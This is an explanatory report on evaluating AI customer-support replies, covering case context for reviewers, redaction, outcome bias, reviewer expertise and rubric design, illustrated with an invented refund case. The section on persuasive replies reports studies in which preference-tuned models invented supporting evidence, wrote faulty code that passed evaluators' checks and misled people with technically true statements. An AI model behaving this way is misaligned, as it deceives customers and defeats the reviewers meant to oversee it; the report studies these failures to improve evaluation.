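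Reviewers need to judge a handover to a human agent separately, because the model's last message is little evidence of how well the handover went. "I'm passing you to a colleague" may be the right reply, or it may come after ten wasted minutes. The reviewer has to judge whether the model should have handed over the case, whether it did so in time and what the human agent received. Gupta and colleagues require a transfer to preserve the full context, since customers judge the whole experience, not just the automated part. If the member in the invented case has to explain her purchase again to the colleague, the handover has partly failed. Reviewers also need a sample of conversations that the model did not hand over, because missed handovers appear only there.

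### Annotation during live support at Airbnb

One way to give reviewers the context is to ask the person who is handling the case. The 40 Airbnb agents who annotated more than 5,000 cases for Zhao and colleagues worked in a messaging channel where customers had to receive a reply within hours, not seconds. Each agent annotated about 11 cases a day alongside their normal work, in four steps:

1. The agent compared two drafts, shown in random order, and marked one as slightly better, better or significantly better.
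2. The agent recorded whether to use the draft and explained the decision in free text.
3. The agent rated the relevance of the documents that the model had used.
4. The agent looked for missing knowledge, such as a policy or an unwritten practice that the case required, and flagged it.

Airbnb had previously collected the first three kinds of annotation offline. Annotators worked from logs and simulated cases, using spreadsheets for the drafts and a separate labelling program for the documents. The new workflow produced higher "agreement" at every step that the team could compare:

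| Step | Offline | During live support |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between drafts | 0.635 | 0.832 |
| Decision to use the draft | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Relevance of documents | 0.436 | 0.923 |

To produce these figures, human experts and a language model looked for conflicts between an agent's annotations and what the agent then did, and the team averaged their scores. For instance, an agent might prefer one draft but send the other, or mark a cancellation policy as irrelevant and then use it to advise a customer. In the check for missing knowledge, the language model also had to judge whether the listed documents were enough to resolve the customer's problem. The figures do not measure whether two reviewers independently reached the same verdict.

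This kind of consistency is useful because an annotation that contradicts the agent's own reply is probably careless. But an agent can be consistently wrong. In the invented refund case, an agent who mistakenly believes that members have 30 days might prefer Reply A to Reply B, send it and mark the general returns page as relevant, and the annotations would not conflict with the reply.

The comparison also changed several things at once, so the rise from 0.436 to 0.923, though large, can't be credited to context alone. The agents had a new tool, real cases and the customer's situation in front of them, and they had written or chosen the reply themselves. An offline annotator working from a log may have been compared with someone else's reply, in which case some conflicts would be differences of opinion.

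### Does the review have to happen live?

A second experiment at Airbnb helps to separate these explanations. Agents used the same tool on about 2,000 cases, either during the conversation or after it had ended. Timing made almost no difference to the first three steps. Only the consistency score for missing knowledge was clearly higher when agents annotated during the conversation (76.5%) rather than afterwards (63.9%).

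The delay did not undo the earlier gains, as it should have if the live conversation itself had caused them. More likely causes are better access to the case, the new tool and agents' familiarity with their own cases. Missing knowledge is probably an exception because noticing it depends on memory. An agent who opens the membership page to check the 45-day rule may not remember an hour later that the model never had it, whereas the drafts and the retrieved documents are still on the screen.

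Even the effect on missing knowledge is less certain than the combined figure suggests, because most of the gain comes from the language model's score, which rose from 57.6% to 76.1%. The score from the human experts rose from 70.3% to 76.8%. The preference scores in this experiment were also only about 67%, compared with 83% in the main comparison, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain the gap.

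They recommend that agents flag missing knowledge at once where the channel allows a short delay, and leave the other steps until after replying. For a company with a separate review team, the result suggests that judgements can wait if the company saves the context. However, the agents who annotated later had handled those cases themselves, so the experiment did not test how well an outsider would judge the cases from the saved records.

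Agents took a median of 1.3 minutes to state a preference, just under 1 minute to decide whether to use a draft, 1.9 minutes on the documents and 1.6 minutes on missing knowledge. At those speeds, 11 cases a day would take about an hour. The averages were much higher and add up to nearly 16 minutes per case, or almost three hours a day. Since the agents reportedly stayed as productive as colleagues who did not annotate, the longest times probably include periods when they left the screen open and did something else. A company planning a similar scheme should still allow more time than the medians, because hard cases do take longer and matter most.

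Zhao and colleagues warn that prolonged annotation could add to agents' workload and tire them. They suggest rotating the task, adjusting it to the workload and scheduling breaks. The pilot was too short to show how quickly quality falls. Checking for consistency would not catch a tired agent who accepts every first draft, because those choices would be perfectly consistent.

### Privacy and redaction

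To judge replies accurately, reviewers need the records that a company has most reason to protect. A support case may contain a name, an address, payment details and anything else the customer mentioned. Gupta and colleagues describe a process at Nubank that removes or masks direct identifiers and hides sensitive financial fields before anyone uses a conversation for evaluation. Access depends on a person's role, expires after a set time and leaves an audit trail. Contracts prohibit outside model providers from training on the bank's data.

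Replacing a name with a code, known as pseudonymisation, does not take the data outside EU privacy law. In January 2025, the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, took the view that such data remains personal if someone can use additional information to link it to an individual, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025). Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* reports that the Board was still working on its guidelines in February 2026. If the invented shop calls its customer "Member 217" but keeps the list of names, its reviewers are still handling personal data.

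Redaction can also remove a fact that reviewers need to judge a reply. Many tools mask dates and numbers because these may identify someone. Without the purchase date, reviewers can't tell that the member is on day 34, so they can't judge any of the three replies. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) deals with a similar problem in 1,000 tutoring transcripts, where numbers that belong to an exercise can look like personal details. A language model checked what earlier redaction had removed and proposed realistic substitutes to fill the gaps. Researchers reviewed its output while developing the method.

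*Redakto* (2026), which presents a tool for anonymising text, reports that most texts remained about as useful after redaction. This is not very reassuring if the exceptions are concentrated in cases about refunds, deadlines and disputed charges, where the answer depends on dates and amounts. *PII-Bench* (2025) tests a more selective approach, in which a system masks only the personal data that is irrelevant to the user's question.

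For support reviews, a company can often replace a personal detail with the fact the policy depends on. Given "Bought 34 days before this message; member", a reviewer can judge the return without seeing the purchase date or the customer's name. But whoever prepares the case must know which facts matter, and an unexpected error may involve one they left out. Reviewers therefore need a way to answer "cannot judge" and request the missing field. If they have to guess, their ratings will probably lean positive, as crowd workers' ratings did without context.

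### Policies and records that change

A reviewer who looks up the policy a month after the reply may find a different rule. If the invented shop introduced its 45-day window only last month, an earlier refusal was correct when the model sent it. The customer's record may also have changed, for example because the order was marked as refunded or the membership lapsed. The company should save the relevant parts of the policy and the customer's record at the time of the reply, or at least note which version of each applied.

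Nubank keeps separate version numbers for its instructions, step-by-step routines, message templates and tool descriptions, mainly so that engineers can change one without rewriting the rest. A reviewer could also use these numbers to find out which versions the model was using on a given day.

When a company tests a new model on old cases, reviewers have to judge each reply by the policy the model received. Otherwise, they would penalise the model for following the document it was given. If the model receives today's policy, the right reply may be the opposite of what the human agent correctly decided under the old one. If the test is meant to repeat the original situation, the model must receive the old policy.

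### Knowing how the case ended

Reviewers should not see how the customer's case turned out, because that could lead to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the person who made it could not have known that result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this bias in 1988 with medical and other decisions, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* repeats their first experiment.

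Knowing the outcome of a case can influence experts' judgments too. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit*, asked 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners to rate the care in four written cases. Each physician was randomly assigned to read about a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome. For a patient with abdominal pain, 88% considered the care adequate after a good outcome, 84% when they did not know the outcome, and 44% after a bad one, although the care was identical. Outcomes had a similar effect in two other cases but none in the fourth, where the care was excellent. Years of experience made no difference.

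van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical*, found the same among 62 doctors who supervise trainees. They gave identical reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The pass mark in the Dutch system is 6, so the outcome moved the average from a pass to a fail. About 97% of their comments concerned the trainee's reasoning and not the outcome, which means that a company could not detect this bias by reading its reviewers' explanations. Asking the supervisors to score again after writing their comments did not help either.

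These were medical cases, and a late refund is less upsetting than a missed diagnosis, so the effect on support reviewers may be smaller. But customers often reveal the outcome in their next message. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024), crowd workers rated 100 film recommendations from 0 to 100, with or without the user's next message. Seeing that message lowered the median rating for usefulness from 70 to 56, and for relevance from 71 to 65.

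Seeing the user's next message improved some of the workers' ratings. The correlation between their usefulness ratings and experts' ratings of user satisfaction rose from 0.55 to 0.66, because the message could reveal that the user had already seen a film, and such a film is not useful however well it fits the request. But some workers also gave high relevance scores to films that did not fit the request, because the user accepted them. In the invented refund case, the member would probably thank the model for Reply C, and a reviewer who reads her thanks may be less inclined to check the refund timetable.

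A review can use information from both before and after the reply if it keeps the two separate. The reviewer first judges the reply using only the context up to the moment the model sent it, including any action the model took at that point. The company then reveals the customer's response, any complaint and the satisfaction score, and the reviewer may add a second verdict without changing the first. The company also needs to choose cases without regard to their outcomes, because if it reviews only conversations that ended in a complaint, it will miss false promises that customers have not yet discovered.

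## Who is qualified to judge a support reply

The full case context helps only a reviewer who can interpret it. Judging a single reply can require several kinds of knowledge, and few people have them all. The table adds details to the invented refund case to show what each kind contributes.

| Kind of knowledge | What it settles (invented examples) | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and procedure | Members have 45 days to return a purchase, and refunds take 5 to 10 working days. | Experienced agents, operations staff |
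| Product | The headphones seem broken, but a reset would fix them. | Technical support staff |
| Law or regulation | If the headphones are faulty, the customer may have legal rights that outlast the 45 days. | Lawyers, compliance staff |
| Language and tone | The reply is polite, clear and natural in the customer's language. | Editors, fluent speakers |
| The customer's own view | She understood the reply and knows what to do next. | The customer |

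Nubank's design principles separate some of these. Gupta and colleagues want replies to be correct (based on verified data), compliant (within regulations and internal rules) and "delightful" (empathetic, concise and natural). But the same three operations analysts labelled every kind of failure, from whether the agent had checked the delivery data to whether its reply was concise. Their knowledge of the bank's procedures clearly qualifies them to judge the delivery check, but they have no obvious advantage over a customer in judging conciseness.

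### Four borderline reviewers

Suppose the invented shop hired an agent last week and trained her on the current policy. She would have handled the refund case correctly, so she counts as an expert reviewer for it. But she is probably not qualified to review a disputed delivery, where the right decision may depend on unwritten practice. A company should therefore qualify reviewers for particular types of case rather than for the whole job.

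By contrast, a veteran who learned the rules last year may approve Reply A, the wrongful refusal, and reject Reply B, which is correct, if the shop introduced the 45-day window only last month. He is also less likely than the new agent to look up the rule, and colleagues are more likely to trust him. He is not an expert reviewer for this case until he learns the new policy.

A lawyer who has never answered a support ticket also does not meet the definition of an expert reviewer, because she could not have handled the case herself. She might approve a reply that sends the customer to a form the shop no longer uses, but she knows better than a support agent whether the false promise in Reply C could bind the shop. The definition suits a reviewer who gives the overall verdict, but it is too strict for one who judges a single criterion.

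The customer is the best authority on whether she understood the reply, but she can't check most of what it tells her. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people played shoppers who needed a product with a particular feature. An AI assistant could see product details that the shoppers could not. The researchers had trained two versions of the assistant on preferences supplied by a language model, one using preferences stated right after a conversation and the other using preferences stated after a simulated outcome.

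Right after the conversation, the shoppers rated the two versions almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether the product they had bought met their needs, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, and 64% of its buyers regretted their purchase. The second version's rating barely changed, at 3.71, and 23% of its buyers had regrets. The shoppers' needs were invented and they chose from prepared questions, so real customers may be more careful. Still, these shoppers' first ratings did not reflect how much better the second version served them.

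### What laypeople miss

Fine-tuned models are especially hard for laypeople to judge, because fine-tuning can make a model sound competent without making it more accurate. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). About 70 crowd workers, comparing answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet this broad training did not improve results on standard tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and some scores fell. In one example, the tuned model explained a machine-learning method in ChatGPT's usual layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the explanation was completely wrong.

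The tests used different questions from the crowd evaluation, and no experts rated the same answers, so we don't know how many wrong answers the workers approved. When Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 6,000 examples of one type of factual question, though, it became much more accurate on that type. A support model trained on its own company's cases is closer to this narrower training and may gain real competence along with the style, but a reviewer who doesn't know the work cannot tell whether it has.

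In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in several versions, some correct and some with deliberate factual or language errors, at lengths of about 50 and 100 words. Raters chose the better of two answers, and Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. A version rated d points above another has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) against it, where a tie counts as half a win.

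Based on the crowd workers' choices, long answers with several major factual errors had a rating of 1025 and short, correct answers had a rating of 970, which gives the long answers an expected score of 58% against the short ones. The experts' choices reversed the order, with ratings of 892 for the long answers and 1029 for the short ones, which gives the short answers an expected score of 69%.

These "experts" were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They had no special knowledge of the questions, so they barely penalized small errors. They rated long answers with one minor error, typically a made-up name or a wrong number, at 1137, compared with 1162 for long correct answers. In customer support, a single wrong number can make a reply unacceptable, as in Reply A. The experts made only 200 comparisons, so small differences between their ratings are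 uncertain. Still, a general education doesn't qualify someone to judge a support reply if they don't know the return policy.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

Machine translation provides a better test of professional knowledge. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-examined entries from a 2020 translation competition, including human translations. Professional translators read each text in the context of the whole document, marked the errors and gave each one a category and a severity. The penalty was 5 points for most major errors, 1 for most minor ones, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse.

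For Chinese to English, the competition had used crowd workers, who compared the entries with a reference translation. They ranked a human translation last of the nine entries they scored in this set. The professionals ranked the same translation second of ten, behind another human translation. Its average error score was 3.62, compared with 5.03 for the best machine translation.

The two evaluations differed in more than the raters' knowledge. For English to German, the competition's raters were a mix of researchers and translators, and the ranking still changed when professionals marked the errors. A human translation that deliberately paraphrased the usual wording rose from tenth place to third.

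Another part of the study better isolates the effect of expertise. Crowd workers and a separate group of professional translators rated the same texts on the same scale from 0 to 6, without marking errors. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers ranked the two human translations second and seventh, while the professionals ranked them first and second. The professionals gave three ratings per passage and the crowd workers one, so some of the difference may be noise. Still, the result suggests that professional knowledge helps even when raters give only a number.

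Crowd workers may have been adequate for judging earlier, weaker systems. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting their use tested older translation systems, so the findings may not apply to better ones. Anyone can recognise a garbled reply, but as models improve, more of the remaining errors are ones only a knowledgeable person would notice.

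### Tone and emotional support

Laypeople may misjudge tone too, even though judging it requires no policy manual. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared crowd workers' ratings with those of three experts on 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. The crowd workers gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 measures. In one set of conversations, the experts considered some responses dismissive, such as "Yea, we all wish things were different". In 48% of those conversations, at least one crowd worker thought the response validated the person's feelings or showed understanding.

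Crowd workers who rated another set of conversations were still less consistent than the experts after an hour of training, even on whether a response tried to explore the other person's feelings. But when rating expressions of warmth or concern, they agreed with the experts' median rating more closely than the experts agreed with each other. Lay raters may therefore be good enough to judge whether a support reply sounds friendly, but not whether it takes the complaint seriously.

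Replies can also be supportive in tone but questionable in content. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model was told to reply as a close friend, told to reply as a therapist, or given no special instructions. Compared with no special instructions, both roles made the replies more soothing, but the model endorsed the poster's account of events or judgement of other people more often as a friend and less often as a therapist.

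Ninety-four American adults looked for such behaviours in 90 of these replies and rated how helpful each reply was. Two clinically trained raters independently assessed 60 of the replies. A majority of the lay raters noticed only 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The lay raters also found the three kinds of reply about equally helpful, with averages between 2.73 and 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4.

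Endorsement can be appropriate, and Chi and colleagues did not test whether it harmed anyone. The trained raters also agreed less about endorsement than about the other behaviours, so their judgments are an imperfect standard. But the same problem could easily occur in customer support. Suppose a customer writes that the courier stole her parcel, and the model replies, "You're right, that was theft." She may find this comforting, but the company doesn't know whether it is true. A reviewer who handles lost parcels would be more likely to object.

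In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed 900 replies from AI assistants, and their individual scores agreed poorly with the average of the others. The researchers suggest that the workers may have lacked subject knowledge or time. A company that hires experts but gives them only a minute per case may therefore get similarly poor agreement.

### Persuasive replies and limited time

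Preference tuning may make errors harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score well on an automated stand-in for human approval. In the study, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, each had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check a piece of code.

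Tuning barely changed how often the models were right, but the evaluators made more mistakes. When the scoring model was trained on general human preferences, the evaluators' error rate on the reading task rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. Among answers that were wrong both before and after tuning, the share the evaluators approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. On the programming task, their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The tuned models learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty code that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

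Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious problems in the training. They explain in a longer account on the forum LessWrong that the software had cut the reading passages to about a tenth of their normal length, so the model usually couldn't have known the answer. The scoring model never saw the passage. Under these conditions, a model can improve its score only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full passages to a newer model that reasoned step by step, its accuracy rose during training. They re-ran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in training software, and that hiding the passage imitated human judges who have no time to check.

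The criticism doesn't change the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers after tuning, but it makes the experiment weak evidence that ordinary preference tuning produces such answers. The experiment may be more relevant to a company whose preference labels come from people without the case context, because those people would also reward a model for sounding right.

Other evidence supports the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that more than 80% of a model's replies received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, but in a shopping test the model made more unverified claims than before and more often misled people with technically true statements. The experiment by Liang and colleagues also found high initial satisfaction with misleading advice, though the preferences used in training were simulated. A company should therefore test its reviewers on replies from the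 current model, since reviewers who caught the previous model's errors may miss the new one's.

### Testing reviewers on known cases

Some studies screen crowd workers by their past record on the platform. Gudibande and colleagues accepted workers with an approval rate of at least 95%, and Wu and Aji required a success rate of 99% over more than 5,000 assignments. Such records are evidence of diligence, but not of any knowledge of the subject. Wen and colleagues came closer to a proper qualification test by training their evaluators on practice examples and checking their error rates.

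Support reviewers should be tested on past cases with settled answers. Candidates receive the full case context, decide whether each reply is fit to send and give a reason. The reason matters because someone might reject Reply C for its tone and never notice the false promise. The correct answers should come from the written policy and the customer's record wherever these settle the matter. At Nubank, the majority verdict of the three analysts decided each label. This is sensible for matters of judgement, but if two of three reviewers go by last year's return window, the majority label will be wrong.

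Overall accuracy is a poor basis for passing a candidate. If 90% of the replies in the test are good, a candidate who approves everything scores 90%. In one of the Nubank datasets, someone who always chose the more common label would have been right 78% of the time. The company should count separately how many faulty replies a candidate approves and how many good ones the candidate rejects.

The test also needs enough faulty replies. Suppose candidates must catch at least 90% of them to pass. The table shows the chance of passing for a careful candidate, who misses 5% of faulty replies on average, and a careless one, who misses 30%. These chances hold if each miss is independent of the others.

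| Candidate | Chance of passing with 10 faulty replies | Chance of passing with 20 faulty replies |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 5% | 91% | 92% |
| Misses 30% | 15% | 4% |

The veteran's mistakes all come from one outdated rule, so he might catch every other faulty reply and pass the test comfortably. The test should therefore include several cases for each recently changed rule, and reviewers should take a short new test whenever an important policy changes.

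Giving candidates a few of the same cases again some days later can reveal who contradicts themselves. Excluding those people can change the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data, and the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Consistency does not establish competence, though, because an experienced reviewer can give the same wrong answer every time.

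### Dividing the criteria

Few companies can afford to have an agent, a product specialist, a lawyer and an editor read every reply. Instead, one reviewer who knows the procedures can give the overall verdict and refer specific questions to others. The lawyer can help write the list of what triggers a legal referral, such as a faulty product, an injury or a threat to sue. In the invented case, a reviewer who reads that the headphones are defective would send the legal question to the lawyer, who would not have to read hundreds of replies about ordinary returns.

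Specialists should judge only what they know. If the editor also scores accuracy, she may approve Reply A because it is clear and polite, and averaging her score with the agent's would hide the error. Reviews should keep judgments about the law or the return window separate, so that high marks for tone cannot offset a mistake.

Some replies need both a support agent and a product specialist to judge them, because each may miss failures the other would catch. The agent may know that a reset would fix a customer's headphones but not that the instructions in the reply are for an older model, while the specialist may not know that the shop offers members a free replacement. For a sample of difficult cases, it is worth having both read the whole reply instead of only their own part.

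### The case against experts

Experts are scarce and expensive. Wu and Aji had experts judge only 200 of 5,280 possible comparisons, citing cost. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking of translation systems required 951 professional ratings per system for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English. They were ranking many similar systems, so a company comparing two models may need fewer. But at five minutes per support reply, even 951 ratings would take experts about 80 hours that they could otherwise spend helping customers.

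Experts also differ in strictness. Six professional translators with roughly equal workloads marked errors in the Chinese-to-English texts. The strictest gave an average error score of 6.27 and the most lenient 3.50. If a company assigned one model's replies to a strict reviewer and another's to a lenient one, it might choose the wrong model.

Support agents may also have a personal interest in the result. An agent who expects the model to replace her has a reason to reject its replies, perhaps without realising it, and a manager who promoted the project has a reason to approve them. The professional translators arguably had a similar interest, and they ranked human translations above every machine's. However, Freitag and colleagues removed the systems' names, shuffled the order and had the translators mark specific errors, which makes simple favouritism a less likely explanation.

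A company can take the same precautions by mixing human agents' replies with the model's and requiring reviewers to cite the rule or fact behind each rejection. Reviewers may still recognise the model's style. A second reviewer from outside the affected team can check some of the rejections. If the first reviewer helped to build the system, the second can also check some of the approvals.

The hardest objection to answer is that experts may misjudge what customers experience. Kumar and colleagues compared experts' and crowd workers' ratings of emotional support with ratings from the people who received it. The crowd workers were closer to the recipients than the experts were on six of nine measures. Median agreement with the recipients was 0.33 for crowd workers and 0.11 for experts, on a scale where 0 is chance. Kumar and colleagues caution that crowd workers and recipients may both have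 tended to rate generously, which would make their judgments look more alike than they were. Even the crowd workers' agreement with the recipients was low, so neither group was a good substitute for asking the recipients themselves.

Companies can easily leave customers out of the definition of quality. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues define a reply's helpfulness as the likelihood that internal experts, such as support agents, would prefer it. Those agents know which replies solve problems, but they also know the company's jargon and can fill in steps that a reply omits.

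Reply B in the invented case, for example, is correct but leaves out details the member needs. An agent would see at once that the member, on day 34, has 11 days left, but the reply doesn't mention this, or whether the headphones have to be posted or received by then. An expert who already knows the answer may not notice that it is missing. The shop could show the reply to a few people who have never worked there and ask what they would do next, and by when. They don't need to know the policy, because the test is whether the reply contains enough information for them to act.

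## Writing a rubric for support replies

If a company only asks whether a reply is good, even well-qualified reviewers may judge different things, such as the return window or the tone. A rubric replaces "good" with written criteria and specifies the answers reviewers can give for each one.

### From notes to questions

To start a rubric, a few reviewers read several dozen real replies in their full context and write down in plain words what is wrong with each. At the invented shop, their notes might include "told a member she had 30 days", "promised the money by tomorrow" and "doesn't say when she has to post them". People who don't know the work can contribute too. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), lay users' criteria emphasised clarity, format and tone more than technical correctness.

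A few dozen replies won't contain every kind of serious error. If an error affects 1% of replies, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none. The team should therefore also search the policy and past complaints for possible errors, such as denying a customer her legal rights.

The team then groups the notes and names each group, for example "decision", "promises" and "next step". *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), which describes a way to derive criteria from experts' comments, recommends clarifying what the existing criteria cover before adding one for a new complaint, and merging two criteria only when they are true duplicates.

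Some of the resulting questions will combine two requirements. Reply A is polite but wrong, so a reviewer can't answer "Is the reply accurate and polite?" with a yes or a no. In *RubricBench*, a collection of 1,147 pairs of answers with a rubric for each, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) allowed exactly one requirement per question. A question needs splitting if a reply could pass one half and fail the other. Accuracy and politeness need separate questions, but "friendly" and "warm" probably don't.

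Finally, the team fixes the allowed answers and writes an example on each side of the boundary between them. The examples should be close calls, because reviewers don't need help with obvious cases. The invented shop's rubric might look like this, with "yes", "no" and "cannot judge" as the allowed answers:

| Criterion | Question | Just passes | Just fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision (critical) | Does the reply allow or refuse the return as the policy requires for this customer on that day? | Allows a member's return on day 45 | Allows a member's return on day 46 |
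| Promises (critical) | Can the shop keep every promise in the reply? | "You will have your money within 10 working days." | "You will have your money within 5 working days." |
| Question | Does the reply answer what the customer asked? | "Yes, you can return them." | "You can find our returns policy online." |
| Next step | If the customer has to do something, does the reply say what, and by which date? | "Please post them by 14 May." | "Send them back. You have 45 days." |
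| Clarity | Would a customer who has never read the policy understand the reply at first reading? | "Quote the return number in your email." | "Quote your RMA." |
| Courtesy | Is the reply polite and free of blame? | "I'm afraid the 45 days have passed." | "You should have sent them sooner." |

A "no" on either critical criterion makes the reply unfit to send, whatever the other answers are.

Before the main review, two or three reviewers should score the same 20 or 30 replies separately and discuss every difference. More precise wording in the rubric often resolves these differences. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), practitioners refining their criteria commonly made them more specific, and some added exclusions or examples.

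The pilot should include replies written by human agents. Even the reference reply in the invented case fails the question about the next step, because it gives no date. If most of the agents' replies fail it too, the shop has to decide whether its agents should start giving dates or whether the criterion is too strict.

### Choosing the allowed answers

A yes-or-no question has only one boundary to explain, while a scale from 1 to 5 has four, and reviewers may draw each of them in a different place. *VideoWeaver* (2026), which evaluates AI-generated videos, uses yes-or-no questions because people may disagree about where "slightly coherent" ends and "moderately coherent" begins. Nubank's analysts also used pass or fail.

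The best number of levels can differ between criteria. In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), participants found five levels more confusing for style than for content. The researchers kept five levels for how closely a reply's meaning matched a reference, but used three for style and a yes-or-no question for whether the reply was reasonable.

Little evidence shows that fewer levels make reviewers more consistent. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two annotators reached a kappa of 0.68 after the researchers merged five levels into two. The paper reports both 0.45 and 0.54 for the original five levels. Yes-or-no questions don't guarantee agreement either. The three annotators in *VideoWeaver* all gave the same answer only 67% of the time.

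Yes-or-no questions lose detail. A barely clear reply and a very clear one both pass, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no criteria may miss nuance in subjective tasks. This matters more when someone wants to improve a particular reply than when a company reviews hundreds, because pass rates such as 92% and 88% still allow a fine-grained comparison. The invented shop could reasonably keep yes-or-no questions for decisions and promises and use three levels for courtesy.

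*Autorubric*, a software framework by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), also supports unordered categories for criteria whose answers don't run from bad to good. A length criterion might offer "too short", "about right" and "too long", where the best answer is in the middle and an average would be meaningless.

The framework also lets reviewers answer "cannot assess" and offers several ways to count that answer. Suppose a reviewer of Reply B has no membership record and can't judge the decision. Reply B scores four out of five, or 80%, if the shop leaves that criterion out, and four out of six, or 67%, if the shop counts it as a failure. If the criterion is critical, the reviewer still needs the record, because neither score shows whether the decision was right.

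### One overall verdict or separate criteria

An overall verdict is quick to give, and it lets the reviewer consider things that nobody thought to put in the rubric. But an engineer can't tell from "not fit to send" what to fix, and reviewers have to keep every criterion in mind at once. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) had nine practitioners grade a model's outputs with a single "good" or "bad". Three of them struggled to remember all their criteria and wanted to grade on each one separately.

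Separate questions may also reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. A reviewer who likes Reply A's tone may be inclined to trust its decision, but she is more likely to notice the mistake if she has to answer a separate question about whether the decision follows the policy.

Judging each criterion separately takes longer. Six criteria for each of 500 replies require 3,000 answers, and 15 criteria would require 7,500. The company also has to decide how to combine the answers into a verdict.

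### Scoring the three replies

The table applies the rubric to the invented refund case. Reply C repeats the human agent's sentence and adds "Your money arrives within 24 hours."

| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision (critical) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Promises (critical) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Next step | Yes | No | No |
| Clarity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
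| Courtesy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unweighted average | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| Verdict if a critical error fails the reply | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Reply A, the wrongful refusal, has the same unweighted average as the correct reply. Its mistake even helps its score, because a customer who is told they can't return the headphones has no next step, so there is no date for the reply to leave out. A scale from 1 to 5 would also hide the error. If Reply A received 1 for its decision and 5 for everything else, it would average 4.3.

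The critical-error rule gives the right result for all three replies. Reply B passes, and the "no" for its next step shows the shop what to improve. A practitioner in the study by Shankar and colleagues wanted a similar distinction between criteria a model may sometimes fail and those it "must absolutely pass".

Contact centres have long treated some errors as critical when they assess human staff. COPC, which publishes a standard for contact centres, has companies set pass-or-fail thresholds for customer-critical, business-critical and compliance-critical errors. According to the trade magazine APAC CIO Outlook, business-critical errors include those that lose revenue unnecessarily, and compliance-critical errors break a law or regulation and could make the company liable. In the invented shop, Reply A's wrongful refusal is a customer-critical error. Accepting a return on day 60 would be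 business-critical, and telling a customer with faulty headphones that she has no legal rights would be compliance-critical.

COPC's *Key Updates at a glance* describes a newer release of the standard that extends this approach to software. AI systems must meet the same training and verification requirements as human staff, and companies must remove people and technology that make frequent errors from customer work until the problem is solved.

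The rule only works if the list of critical criteria is short. Suppose the shop made all six criteria critical and a model passed each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. Only 74% of its replies would pass, and many of the failures would be for things like a missing date. The pass rate would no longer distinguish a model that omits dates from one that wrongly refuses returns.

### Marking errors by severity

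Reviewers can mark errors by severity instead of answering a fixed list of questions. Professional translators did this for Freitag and colleagues, using a version of a method called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). The default weights in *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to the method, are 0 for a neutral remark, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for the most severe.

For support replies, a minor error could be one that the customer can easily live with. A major error would make the reply hard to use without making it unfit to send, and a critical error would make it unfit to send. With the weights above as an illustration, the invented replies score as follows:

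| Reply | Errors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wrongful refusal (critical, 25) | 25 |
| B | No date for the return (minor, 1) | 1 |
| C | False promise about the money (critical, 25), no date for the return (minor, 1) | 26 |

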